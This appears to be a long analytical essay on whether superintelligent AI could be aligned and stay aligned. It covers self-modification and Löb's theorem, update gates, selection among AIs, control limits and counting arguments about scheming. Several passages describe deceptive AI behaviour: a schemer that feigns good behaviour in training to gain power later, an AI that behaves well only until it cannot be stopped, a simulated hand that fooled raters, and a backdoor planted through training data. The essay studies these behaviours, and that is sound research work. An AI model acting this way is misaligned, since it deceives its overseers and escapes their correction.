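| What ants would want if they understood what humans do | A council argues over theories of ant preferences and sends some ants off at nearly the speed of light |

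Conitzer finds none of these completely satisfactory and doubts that a satisfactory kind exists.

Unlike ants, people can ask what a plan would do to them. A patient can sensibly agree to an operation without knowing any biochemistry if the surgeon tells her the risk of dying and what her life will be like afterward. Ants that could understand that much would have rejected the anteater farms. Conitzer considers the possibility that people, with enough help, could always usefully weigh in on a superintelligence's decisions. He doubts that anyone can be confident of this, noting that people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century. But patients decide whether to have an MRI scan, which depends on quantum physics, by asking about its effects.

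This reply works only if the AI explains things honestly. Spizzirri's remaining reason is that an AI's own activity changes the meaning of the words people use for their values. "Transparency" once meant giving clear explanations, but a system can now give a clear and convincing explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer, and raters can't tell the difference. "Consent" meant explicit approval, but an assistant that has built an emotional bond with its users may get them to approve things they would otherwise have refused. He argues that retraining on new preferences does not solve this, because the system keeps changing what the words mean.

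An AI could also defer to what people would conclude after learning more and thinking it over. Vinding objects that there is no predetermined conclusion to find. He argues that a brain holds too little information to settle future dilemmas, and that our ancestors of ten million years ago had no preferences about colonizing space. He adds that small changes can reverse a person's views. After encountering some arguments that were new to him, he gave up classical utilitarianism, which weighs happiness against suffering, for a version that gives priority to reducing suffering. Conitzer similarly doubts that it means anything to ask what ants would want if they understood physics, because they would no longer be ants.

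Both objections count against an AI that predicts people's considered judgment and acts on it immediately. An AI can defer without predicting anything, by leaving a choice open until people have had time to learn about it and make up their minds. Some opportunities will be lost in the meantime, but this approach doesn't require the answer to exist in anyone's head today. Conitzer also mentions a long period of reflection as one way forward. He suggests that aligning a superintelligence really well may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that it would require solving every problem in philosophy. But he compares this to the hardest problems in computing, for which people still find useful approximations when they cannot find an exact and efficient method.

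### When the demand is only to avoid catastrophe

Humans do not cause most of the ants' misfortunes. Disease kills the colonies in four of the memoirs, and would have done so without humans. Only the anteater farms leave the ants worse off than they would have been alone. So Conitzer's argument is mainly about benefits that people would miss out on, and he allows that they might settle for less. It is a serious objection to Carlsmith's standard, which requires safe access to a superintelligence's main benefits, but a weak objection to tolerant alignment.

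Conflicts between people's values also become a much weaker objection. Vinding accepts that people who disagree strongly can still compromise on coarse safety rules for machines. A rule against killing everyone doesn't require a theory of the ideal population or a ranking of libraries and parks.

Shifting concepts are harder to dismiss, because they can affect even a rule against killing. Suppose an AI offers to copy everyone's mind into a computer and dispose of the bodies. Some people would call this survival and others extinction, and no existing rule against killing was written with it in mind. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent helps here, because it avoids unprecedented events without anyone having to define them. But it would also avoid many changes that people might come to welcome.

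Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is a serious problem for an AI with no normative assumptions, because such an AI cannot rule out that human preferences are the reverse of what they seem, and acting on that reading would mean doing what people most want to avoid. Ruling it out takes far less than a complete theory of human irrationality. Assuming that people who run from fires generally want to live helps a great deal, even if the AI never learns whether someone who ordered a salad really wanted it.

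The argument that holds up best concerns an AI that behaves well only until nobody can stop it. Such an AI could pass every test that people can safely run and then cause the catastrophe that the tolerant standard is meant to exclude. Arvan and Lutz show that people can't distinguish it from a trustworthy AI by its good behavior under supervision unless they also know something about which rules training favors or can see how the AI reaches its decisions. They do not show that training would produce such an AI, or that a trustworthy one is impossible.

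## Whether an aligned mind could stay aligned

Even if training produces a trustworthy superintelligence, it may later rewrite its own code, make millions of copies of itself or compete with other AIs, and any of these could change what it wants. Tolerant alignment covers a system's whole life, so an AI that is devoted to people for ten years and then loses interest in them does not meet the standard.

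The main reason for optimism is the argument that a superintelligence which wants human welfare would refuse changes to that goal, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. It would also try to build successors that share the goal.

This works only if the agent judges the future by its present goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts how Tom Everitt and colleagues showed this in 2016 by comparing three designs. Suppose an AI expects to raise human welfare to 60 on a scale of 100, but could instead rewrite its goal so that every state of the world scores 100. An AI that uses its present goal predicts that it would stop helping people after the change, so it keeps its goal. An AI that scores the future by whatever goal it will have then gives the rewrite 100 and its current plan 60, so it rewrites itself. The third design ignores the possibility that its goal could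 change. It doesn't distinguish actions that alter the goal from actions that don't, so it may alter the goal by accident.

Everitt's agents are ideal reasoners. Tětek and colleagues (2020) studied agents with various flaws and found that if an agent sometimes fails to pick its best action, the ability to modify itself can make a small misalignment grow exponentially. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists as an open question whether goals and safeguards persist when AI systems based on language models revise themselves over long sequences of updates.

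### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

Gandhi knows what the pill would do, but an AI designing a smarter successor can't know what the successor will do in each situation. If it could, it would already be as smart as the successor. It has to base its trust on something more general, such as how the successor makes decisions. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem for agents that act only on proofs, and found an obstacle in a theorem that the logician Martin Löb had published in 1955.

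Let *T* be a set of axioms that includes arithmetic, and let φ be any statement. Löb's theorem is:

If *T* proves "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true", then *T* proves φ.

Someone who trusts *T* believes "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true" for every φ. According to the theorem, *T* can prove this implication only for statements it already proves. The proof uses a sentence *L* that amounts to "if *T* proves *L*, then φ". Gödel's methods make it possible to write such a self-referring sentence in the language of arithmetic.

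1. Assume that *T* proves "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true".
2. Now reason inside *T*, and suppose that *T* proves *L*. Then *T* also proves that it proves *L*, since checking a proof is mechanical.
3. *L* amounts to "if *T* proves *L*, then φ", so *T* can combine these two facts to prove φ.
4. By the assumption in step 1, φ is true. So *T* has shown that if it proves *L*, then φ.
5. But that is just what *L* states, so *T* has proved *L*. By step 4, it has therefore proved φ.

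Suppose an AI, A, is considering whether to switch on a successor, B. Each acts only if it can prove from *T* that the action is safe. A knows this about B, so A knows that *T* proves the safety of whatever B does. To conclude that whatever B does will *be* safe, A needs to prove from *T*, for every action, "if *T* proves this action safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, if *T* proved this statement about poisoning a reservoir, it would also prove that poisoning the reservoir is safe. The same holds for every action, so either *T* proves every action safe, which makes its proofs of safety worthless, or A cannot justify switching on B.

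An AI can approve a successor that reasons from weaker axioms. Call ordinary arithmetic *T*₀. Let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus an axiom that *T*₀ proves only true statements, let *T*₂ be *T*₁ plus the same axiom about *T*₁, and so on. An AI that reasons from *T*₁₀ can approve a successor that reasons from *T*₉, and so on down to *T*₀. The tenth successor reasons from *T*₀ and cannot approve a successor that uses the same axioms. This is not a promising route to superintelligence, because each generation is worse at reasoning than the one before.

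Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two partial remedies. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes each as an endless sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of reasoning power. The paper proposes another remedy, which adds to arithmetic a notion of what a reasoner may assert, distinct from what it can prove. The resulting systems can affirm their own soundness in that sense.

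Logicians have also looked for the rules that cause the problem. The proof above assumes a reasoner that accepts whatever it can prove, accepts the consequences of what it accepts, and knows what it accepts. Most standard logics of knowledge and belief include these rules, and *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that these logics become inconsistent once they can express self-referring sentences. It offers two weaker logics that avoid the problem and still resemble human knowledge and belief.

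Löb's theorem is about proof, and people trust one another without proof. Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not prove that such agents would trust their successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketched the first theorems of that kind. It defines an agent as trusting its later self if the agent would not prefer to modify that later self when given the chance. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them has no motive to change them, so that they repeat through time like tiles across a floor.

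Their simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses its whole plan at once, including a response to every possible observation. They assume that reward depends on what the agent does and not on how it thinks. For any plan in which a robot rewires its own circuits with a soldering iron, there is another in which it only pretends to use the iron and then behaves exactly as the rewired robot would have. Both plans look the same from outside, so they earn the same reward, and the robot never has a reason to prefer the rewiring.

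No real agent could choose all its responses in advance, so Demski and colleagues also considered an agent that makes one decision at a time. Such an agent can get stuck. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too, though it would be better off if it could rewire itself to press green. Demski and colleagues have to assume that such cases don't arise. They also assume that each self-modification changes only one response and can't set off further modifications.

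Their strongest assumption is that the agent can estimate how good its future choice will be as accurately as if it already knew the choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up, relaxes this assumption. If the agent's estimate can fall short by up to ε, no self-modification looks more than ε better to it than leaving itself alone. This error disappears only if the agent's self-knowledge keeps improving as it learns.

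Demski and colleagues expect even their next round of results to be "woefully unrealistic". The theorems also apply whatever the agent's goals are, so a paperclip maximizer that met the conditions would be just as stable as an agent that loved humanity. And they concern what an agent has a motive to do, so an agent with no wish to change may still change by mistake.

### Updates that pass every test

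One way to make such a mistake is to accept an update that tests well. AI systems already propose changes to their own code and instructions, and an automatic gate, such as a set of tests or a reward model, accepts or rejects each one. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved that no gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The update in their proof, like the AI that contains a copy of its own checker, consults the gate and then behaves so that the verdict is wrong. The result holds even for a gate that makes random choices and has to be right only two times in three.

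If the gate scores each update with a test that always finishes, and the list of updates is finite, checking them all will find one that improves the test score, if one exists. But Moser and colleagues also constructed a chain of updates in which every step raises the test score and lowers the true score. Suppose each update to a medical AI lets it answer one more test question correctly but makes it wrong about ten more rare diseases that the test leaves out. After 50 updates, none of which looked suspicious, it does better on 50 test questions and worse on 500 diseases.

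This is another existence claim, so it doesn't show that such chains are common. They become more likely if whatever proposes the updates has learned what the gate rewards. The people in charge may also become less able to correct the system. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) points out that a finite number of corrections may no longer teach an AI a general lesson if it enlarges its own capacity without limit. A thousand corrections might be enough for a system that can learn only simple rules, but a much larger system could memorize all thousand and change nothing else.

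Gumbau Mezquita (2026) concludes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that nobody can certify that a system will stay safe unless its behavior has stopped changing. This is too strong, because the program that prints only 0 and 1 could rewrite almost all of its code and still never print 2 if the hardware protected a fixed filter on its output.

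A careful AI can also refuse any change it is unsure about. An AI that accepts no updates at all never drifts because of a bad one. But a cautious AI also rejects some real improvements, so a less careful rival could get ahead.

### Competition between AIs

*Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, an essay on LessWrong's mirror site, compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point.

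An aligned AI might be like a pencil balanced on its tip. The pencil may stand for a long time, but eventually a small disturbance will knock it over, and it won't stand up again by itself. An AI that spends no effort on a goal like making paperclips would get better at surviving than one that does, and would eventually replace it.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, makes the case in more detail. The essayist grants that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible but doubts that one would last. It would have to keep translating "paperclip" into new concepts as its understanding of physics deepened, go on caring about paperclips after learning that the goal was an accident of training, and hold off rivals that want only more intelligence and more options. These burdens would put it at a disadvantage, so over time selection would favor the rivals.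 The essayist doesn't expect the winners to be kind to humans, and a wish for human welfare would be the same sort of burden.

Whether this matters depends on how big the burden is and how long the race lasts. Christiano's 5 percent handicap did little harm in a single race, but even a small handicap compounds. If a rival's resources grow 1 percent a year faster than a friendly AI's, the ratio of the rival's resources to the AI's grows by a factor of about 21,000 in a thousand years.

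The burden might also be tiny. An AI that left Earth to humans and used the rest of the sunlight would give up less than one part in two billion of the Sun's energy. If a rival that also took Earth grew faster by that fraction each generation, it would need about 1.5 billion generations to double in size relative to the friendly AI. The friendly AI would give up a much larger share in the early years, when all the resources within reach are on Earth. It would also be at a disadvantage against a rival willing to take humans hostage.

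Selection doesn't have to favor intelligence either. A commenter on the essay pointed out that ants are enormously successful, and that if small programs could copy themselves using almost no resources, selection might favor the fast and numerous. The essayist lists observations that would count against the theory, such as self-modifying AIs that keep arbitrary goals without drifting toward general power, or agents with narrow goals that regularly beat agents that pursue intelligence. Nobody has run such a contest among AIs that could improve themselves without limit.

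The essayist thinks the strongest objection is that a single AI could win early, stop all competition, and then tolerate inefficiency. The essayist replies that this AI would still need intelligence to repair itself, police its descendants and anticipate threats. But needing intelligence doesn't require giving up a goal, just as a hospital can need money every day and still exist to treat patients.

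### Whether a mind can be of one piece

An AI without rivals might still face competition among its own parts. A writer in the magazine Palladium argues that no mind or government can be fully unified, so an AI that took over the world would lose its coherence and its values. Any large system needs specialized parts, as a state needs an army, a treasury and intelligence agencies. Even if the parts agree on ultimate values, they compete for resources, and without an outside enemy nothing forces them to cooperate. The writer adds that success changes the world until the old values no longer fit it, as has happened to the American idea of liberty since the 18th century.

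Generals and treasury officials also have careers and families, which accounts for some of their rivalry. The parts of an AI might have no purposes beyond the shared one. Two such parts could still disagree about the best plan, but each would want the other's plan adopted if it was better. The writer's evidence comes from humans and their institutions, so it doesn't establish how copies of a single program would behave.

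The writer also takes Löb's theorem and Gödel's theorems as a sign that the trouble is mathematical, but Löb's theorem is better evidence for the other side. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a program called FairBot that plays a game in which each player gains by cheating the other, but both do better if neither cheats. FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other. Let φ be "both cooperate". If φ has a proof, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes φ true. So arithmetic proves "if φ has a proof, then φ is true", and by Löb's theorem it proves φ, so both FairBots find a proof.

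Real programs can't search forever, but the result still holds when the search is limited. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves that two copies of a similar program, which looks only for proofs up to a given length, cooperate if that length is great enough. An AI's copies in two data centers could in principle avoid a war this way, but they would need to read each other's code and prove things about it. Copies that have learned different things for years may be much harder to reason about than FairBot.

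### What the hardware needs

Ellen and Landry's argument would apply even to a perfectly united AI, because it doesn't depend on what the AI wants. Ellen sets it out in *The control problem: unsolved or unsolvable*. Its premises are roughly these:

1. The AI is self-sufficient, meaning that its machinery maintains and reproduces its own parts without human help.
2. The parts vary, because the code keeps learning and the hardware keeps wearing out and being replaced.
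3. Some variants happen to affect their surroundings in ways that help them last, work or spread. These become more common, whether or not anything planned it.
4. Conditions that suit artificial parts lie far outside the narrow range that humans need. Chips don't need oxygen, for example, and tolerate a much wider range of pressures.
5. Any controller has to detect effects, model them and correct them, and it can do this for only a small part of all the effects its machinery has.

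Ellen infers that the uncorrected effects will slowly push the planet toward conditions that suit the machines and kill people. He holds that this becomes nearly certain given enough time.

A commenter replied that an aligned superintelligence would see the danger and avoid it, since it could design a successor with error correction so good that its copies would almost never become corrupted before the end of the universe. For digital data, the arithmetic supports the commenter. Suppose an AI stores three copies of each bit, compares them every day and restores any copy that differs from the other two. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks, the chance that at least two of the three are wrong at a given check is about 3 in 10^12. A goal that takes a trillion bits to write down would then suffer about three errors a day, which is too many. With nine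 copies and majority voting, the chance of even one uncorrected error in a billion years is about 1 in 20,000.

Selection needs variation, so it can hardly change a goal that an AI copies this accurately. But the calculation assumes that errors are independent, and a bug in the program that compares the copies could corrupt all nine at once.

Ellen answered that error correction preserves the code but doesn't control its effects. His example is a backdoor, which an attacker creates by slipping data into a network's training set so that the network behaves normally until it meets a particular trigger. Comparing copies of the network wouldn't reveal the backdoor, because every stored bit is exactly as training left it. He also argued that monitoring the side effects of some components takes more components, which have side effects of their own, and that new code may do harm before an inspector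 finishes examining it. Testing the code in isolation first wouldn't fully solve this, because it may behave differently once it interacts with everything else.

All this makes complete control impossible, but people can survive without it. A controller can ignore most microscopic effects if it watches what human life depends on, such as temperature, clean water and the composition of the air. The atmosphere holds about 1,200 trillion tons of oxygen, so removing even 1 percent would mean disposing of 12 trillion tons, which a superintelligence would hardly overlook.

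Other dangers are easier to miss. Industry used chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators for more than 40 years before chemists worked out in 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer, and governments agreed to limit them in 1987. The example supports both sides, since a dangerous side effect went unnoticed for decades and people then corrected it in time. Ellen writes that the question is whether the possible degree of control exceeds the necessary degree, but neither he nor his critics have estimated either one.

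Several of his premises are empirical, and nobody has tested them because no self-sufficient machinery exists. We don't know how much harmful variation would get past a superintelligent controller, how strongly selection would act on it, or whether machines would need to change Earth when they could spread into space instead.

The closest natural comparison may be cancer, in which selection among a body's own cells favors those that multiply. Even large bodies suppress it fairly well. Elephants have roughly a hundred times as many cells as humans but die of cancer less often, partly because they carry extra copies of a gene that stops damaged cells from dividing. However, these defenses evolved because they keep bodies alive. Safeguards that protect humans might do nothing for the AI's own survival, in which case selection would not maintain them and the AI would have to do so deliberately.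 Failure would also be harder to recover from, because other elephants live on when one dies of cancer, but a single AI in charge of the world would have no replacement.

Even a small risk makes disaster nearly certain in the long run if it never shrinks. At 0.5 percent per century, the chance of avoiding disaster for 100,000 years is less than 1 percent. But if the risk starts at 0.5 percent and halves every century, the total risk stays below 1 percent forever. Ellen's conclusion therefore requires both that control is always incomplete and that the risk stays high enough for long enough, despite whatever an AI trying to reduce it might learn.

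## How rare aligned minds are and whether training can find them

One can accept that an aligned superintelligence is possible and still argue that almost all possible superintelligences are unaligned, so whatever people build will almost certainly be unaligned too. This is a counting argument, an inference that we should expect to get the more common kind of thing. Whether it works depends on how we count possible superintelligences and whether building an AI is like drawing one at random.

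### Most by what measure

Any claim about what "most" members of a large set are like depends on a measure, a rule for how much weight each part of the set carries. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to show how much the choice of measure can matter. The paradox concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle, a straight line between two points on it, is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. The probability is one third if you pick the chord's two endpoints at random. It is one half if you pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius. It is one quarter if you pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has it as its midpoint. All three methods look reasonable, so the question has no answer until someone specifies how to draw the chord.

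"Most minds are unaligned" has the same gap. If we count every program up to a trillion bits equally, nearly all of them crash or do nothing of interest, and a judge function that accepts silence would accept the silent ones. The claim has to be about capable minds, and it needs a rule for how much each one counts. A commenter on the essay suggested considering every possible setting of the weights, the numbers that determine what a neural network does, in a language model with a quadrillion layers. The commenter thought that some settings would produce a superintelligence and that a vanishingly small share of those would be friendly. Almost any other measure would give the same result, the commenter thought, unless someone deliberately wrote a lot of specific information about friendliness into it.

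That is plausible, and it would be a good reason never to build a superintelligence by setting its weights at random. The essayist replied with an example from biology. Among all possible DNA sequences that would grow into an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a vanishingly small share would produce legs, since most would produce blobs of brain tissue. Yet legs are common among real animals, because evolution favors them on land. The essayist added that nobody knows how hard it is to set up a process that favors not killing people as reliably as evolution favors legs.

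Earlier in the exchange, the commenter gave made-up numbers to illustrate the role of counting. The chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly might be one in 10^9999. If developers start from a model that has already learned from human text, the chance might be 20 percent, and further training might raise it to 50 percent. On this view, counting gives only a starting probability, and almost all the work is in finding out how training changes it.

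### Many motives that paint the barn red

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. A passage quoted in *IABIED Book Review* (2026) calls a mature AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained." Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody can predict those preferences, but they are sure people would not like them. The review points out that the two claims are consistent, because someone who can't predict the winning lottery number can still be sure of losing.

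The book's argument does not assume that developers pick minds at random. Its online supplement gives the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might have come to like smooth arm movements, approving looks, bright colors or some mixture of these. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted, but they would lead to very different behavior in a much smarter AI with many more options.

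*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page of the supplement, explains why Yudkowsky and Soares expect strange motives instead of the intended one. Squirrels hoard nuts because ancestors that hoarded were more likely to survive the winter. Storing nuts as part of a plan to pass on genes would require a far more sophisticated brain, so evolution found the instinct first. Humans similarly evolved a taste for sugar instead of a taste for nutrition. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same of gradient descent, which trains neural networks by changing their weights in many small steps, each in a direction that improves the network's score. It therefore tends to use whatever mechanism improves the score most easily.

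*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives a more exact argument of this type. Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins during each training task. A high-scoring AI might want gold coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. These goals are fairly specific, but an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible over all of time could also score highly. If it understands that it is in training, it may collect coins so that the developers leave its goal alone and it can gain power later. Carlsmith calls such an AI a schemer. Nearly any other long-term goal, such as making staples or happiness, could also motivate scheming, which means many more possible schemers than non-schemers would score highly.

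Even if most high-scoring models would be schemers, Carlsmith does not think it follows that training will probably produce one, because training may favor some types of model over others. He compares this to guessing where Bob ate dinner. If Bob prefers Mexican food, he probably went to a Mexican restaurant, even if the area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Carlsmith relies on a weaker version of the argument, which he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone has a strong reason to expect training to avoid it. He put the probability of scheming at about 25 percent for an AI that is somewhat better than human, pursues goals, understands its situation and is trained with standard methods.

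### The same count says that networks cannot learn

Suppose a network learns from labeled pictures of cats and dogs and then has to label 1,000 new ones. There are 2^1000 ways to label the new pictures, all consistent with the labeled pictures it has already seen. A labeling drawn at random would be completely correct with probability of about one in 10^301, and would get at least 900 right with probability of about one in 10^161. Yet trained classifiers often get well over 900 right.

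Belrose and Pope (2024) argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that counting arguments fail for neural networks. Their example is a network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so roughly 10^430,096,561 functions answer all 992 correctly. Almost none of those functions gets even half of the remaining problems right, but the network learned to add.

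Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data, so an inability to represent bad functions can't explain why networks succeed. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by rewarding networks for doing badly on a set of pictures held out from the main training. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on their training pictures and no better than chance on new ones. In weight space, many of these bad networks were close to the good one that ordinary training found, which got 98.5 percent of new pictures right. So training can't be like drawing at random from the networks that fit the data.

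Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares the case for doom to the creationist claim that a working protein is as unlikely as a tornado assembling a Boeing 747. Chance would be very unlikely to produce the eye's green-sensitive protein from nothing, but it is about 96 percent similar to the red-sensitive one, so evolution needed only small changes. AI developers likewise start from existing models and human data. Gyges is right that a large space of possibilities doesn't make something hard to reach, and that some of Yudkowsky's earlier writing invites readers to think it does. But the barn argument is about what selection rewards. Evolution produced eyes, despite the odds against getting them by chance, because seeing helped animals survive, and it produced tapeworms for the same sort of reason.

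Some commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay defended counting programs instead of functions. The absurd prediction comes from giving every function equal weight, but counting programs gives more weight to functions that many programs compute. Suppose programs are 100 bits long and the computer ignores any bits after the working part. If a program that adds correctly takes 20 bits, the other 80 can be anything, so 2^80 programs add correctly. A program that memorizes the training answers might need 70 bits to store them and look them up. The other 30 bits would determine its answers elsewhere, so there are 2^30 such programs. The programs that add outnumber the ones that memorize by about 10^15 to one.

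Some ways of counting do predict that networks learn, but they can still make good goals rare. Suppose every program in the space is a capable schemer with 20 bits that name its final goal, and one of the million or so possible goals is helpfulness. All of these programs give the right answers in training, but only about one in a million has the right goal. The commenter who made this argument admitted that it applies only to AIs capable of scheming, which excludes the simple game-playing networks of the time. Nobody has shown that real training weights networks in this way. And once we weight programs by their simplicity, the result depends mostly on that weighting and very little on the number of programs.

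Belrose and Pope concluded that the chance of scheming arising by itself is perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Refuting an argument for scheming isn't enough to justify such a low number, so they also need positive reasons to think scheming unlikely. They offer two. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change only a little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it can escape. Scheming also takes chains of if-then reasoning, which they think are hard for networks because deep networks behave like collections of shallow ones. This second reason is much weaker for models that write out thousands of words of reasoning before they answer.

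### Differences that the reward does not pick up

Training a model to recognize cat pictures is an easy case because the labels are nearly always right and the new pictures resemble the old ones. Training favors whatever scores well, which here is also what people want but with an assistant may not be. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the training data do not clearly separate "do what's genuinely helpful" from "do what makes the human say you're being helpful". If raters sometimes approve of a bad answer, training will favor the second motive wherever the two conflict, however much data the developers collect. A commenter on another essay recalls an early experiment in which human raters judged whether a simulated hand had grasped a ball. The hand learned to look as if it were holding the ball, because that was easier and the raters couldn't tell the difference.

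Better training data can teach a network which of two goals to pursue, if people know which goals they need to distinguish. Researchers trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game, on levels where the coin was always at the end. When they moved the coin, the network ignored it and ran to the end. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay notes that putting the coin in random places in just a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this. The network could have learned any number of strange rules that fit the new levels, but it learned to go to the coin. The researchers could fix the problem because they had thought of both goals and because a failure in a video game does no harm. They could not do the same to distinguish the goal "serve people" from "serve people until it is safe to stop".

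Belrose and Pope think it is a mistake to look for a true goal behind an AI's behavior. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that natural selection cannot distinguish frogs that aim at flies from frogs that aim at little black dots, since nearly all the dots around frogs are flies. They reply that evolution only has to produce frogs that "behave the right way in all scenarios they are likely to encounter", and that the same is true of training. This is a good answer for frogs in a pond, but a superintelligence would create situations that its training never included. A person could do the same to a frog with black pellets, and then it would matter whether the frog aims at flies or at dots.

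### How much selection it takes

We can measure how rare a target is by how much selection it takes to find it. Each bit of selection halves the remaining possibilities, so finding a target that makes up one part in 2^*k* of a space takes *k* bits. For example, a reader can find any word in a dictionary of 131,072 (2^17) words in about 17 steps by opening it in the middle, checking which half the word is in, and repeating with that half.

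Carlsmith applies this to scheming. If there were 2^100 schemer-like goals that score well for every non-schemer-like one, and each step of gradient descent supplied at least one bit, 100 extra steps would be enough to overcome those odds. Training a very large model may take more than a million steps. By the same measure, the commenter's one in 10^9999 comes to about 33,000 bits, or a little more than a page of text. Large language models learn from trillions of words, and if each word supplied one relevant bit, a trillion words would supply 30 million times as many bits as needed.

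Carlsmith's 100 steps are enough only if something in training favors the non-schemer. If two models give the same answers in training, rewarding those answers doesn't change the odds between them, however many steps there are. Carlsmith suggests that a schemer may do slightly worse at the task because it has to spend effort working out how good behavior serves its long-term goal and looking for chances to escape. Developers could increase this disadvantage by putting models under time pressure. He thinks it may well outweigh any advantage schemers have from being able to choose simple goals, but he presents this as a guess.

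The difficulty of a search also depends on what the searcher learns from each failure. Looking in the wrong half of a dictionary eliminates half of the words. A wrong guess at a 128-bit encryption key eliminates only one of 2^128 possible keys and gives no hint about where the right one is. At a trillion guesses a second, finding the key would take about five billion billion years on average. If each guess eliminated half of the remaining keys, it would take 128 guesses.

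### Writing values out and pointing to them

Human values may take a great deal of information to specify from scratch. Yudkowsky has long argued that they are also fragile, since a future with everything people value except conscious experience would be worthless. But developers start with a model that has learned to predict human writing, which must already contain a lot of information about what people mean by "honesty" and "harm". Carlsmith points out that schemers need these concepts as much as other models do, because they have to work out what their trainers want. The two types of model therefore differ only in the information needed to point to a concept and use it as a goal. If a model has a million concepts, pointing to one of them takes about 20 bits.

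Training differs from evolution in important ways. Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, argues that evolution could not have made our ancestors care about spreading their genes as such, because they had no concept of it, whereas a network will presumably have a concept of human values during its training. Pope also argues that evolution could change only the brain's learning process and its built-in rewards, while gradient descent changes the network's own thinking directly. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, adds that no engineer could pause evolution, check its progress and try clever tests.

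Pope also thinks that the minds people could build soon make up a tiny and fairly uniform part of the space of possible minds. Researchers have trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters by adjusting only 40 independent quantities. Different training runs on similar data produce such similar networks that researchers can stitch parts of them together. Training data also come mostly from human text. If Pope is right, counting all possible minds tells us almost nothing about the next one people build. However, similar minds could all share the same flaw.

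*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* applies the point about concepts to obedience. Models trained to follow instructions on narrow tasks, such as answering questions in English, also followed instructions about programming and in other languages. The essay explains this by arguing that the models already had the concept of following instructions, so a little data was enough to point to it.

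In *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such training makes human concepts more prominent in an AI's thinking, but deny that an AI that has learned the words for what we value will then pursue those things as we mean them. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* adds that a system can predict what many different people would write without being like any of them. A model could predict what kind people would write without being kind, just as a good crime novelist can predict what a murderer would do next without wanting to murder anyone.

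Both sides could be right about the concepts. If a model already has a concept, training needs little information to select it, but training may still select a different one. Many concepts are close to "what is good for people", including "what people ask for", "what people approve of" and "what a kind person would say". Telling the right one from 10,000 similar concepts takes only about 13 more bits. Each of those bits has to come from examples where some of the concepts lead to different answers and the trainers reward the answer that fits the right concept. Examples that rule out "what people ask for" are easy to find, because people often ask for things that are bad for them. It is much harder to rule out "what careful experts would approve of", because the trainers have to know something that the experts don't.

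### From rare to difficult, and from difficult to impossible

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* says the arguments in Yudkowsky and Soares's book are compatible with a probability of AI takeover anywhere between 10 and 90 percent. A commenter objected that "it could go either way" sometimes only means that someone hasn't done the calculation. Someone who doesn't know the last digit of 139!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 139, might give each of the ten digits an equal chance. But one of the factors is 10, so the last digit must be 0. The commenter thinks Yudkowsky has found reasoning about AI that is less obvious at first but roughly as hard to dismiss once someone spells it out. The example works at least as well against counting arguments, because giving each digit an equal chance is a counting argument, and it gives the correct answer a probability of only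 10 percent.

The possibility of an aligned superintelligence likewise doesn't show how likely people are to build one. Even if such minds are rare, they may not be hard to find, depending on how people search. The same essay suggests a search in small steps. Developers would first train AIs that reliably follow instructions on research tasks that take a human expert a year, where people can still check the work. Those AIs would then build successors that are trustworthy on two-year tasks, and so on. No AI in the chain would have to align something much smarter than itself, and each stage would provide information about where to search next. A critic in the comments replied that nobody can yet tell whether a proposed change makes an AI more trustworthy or only better at evading oversight. If that is right, the steps provide no such information.

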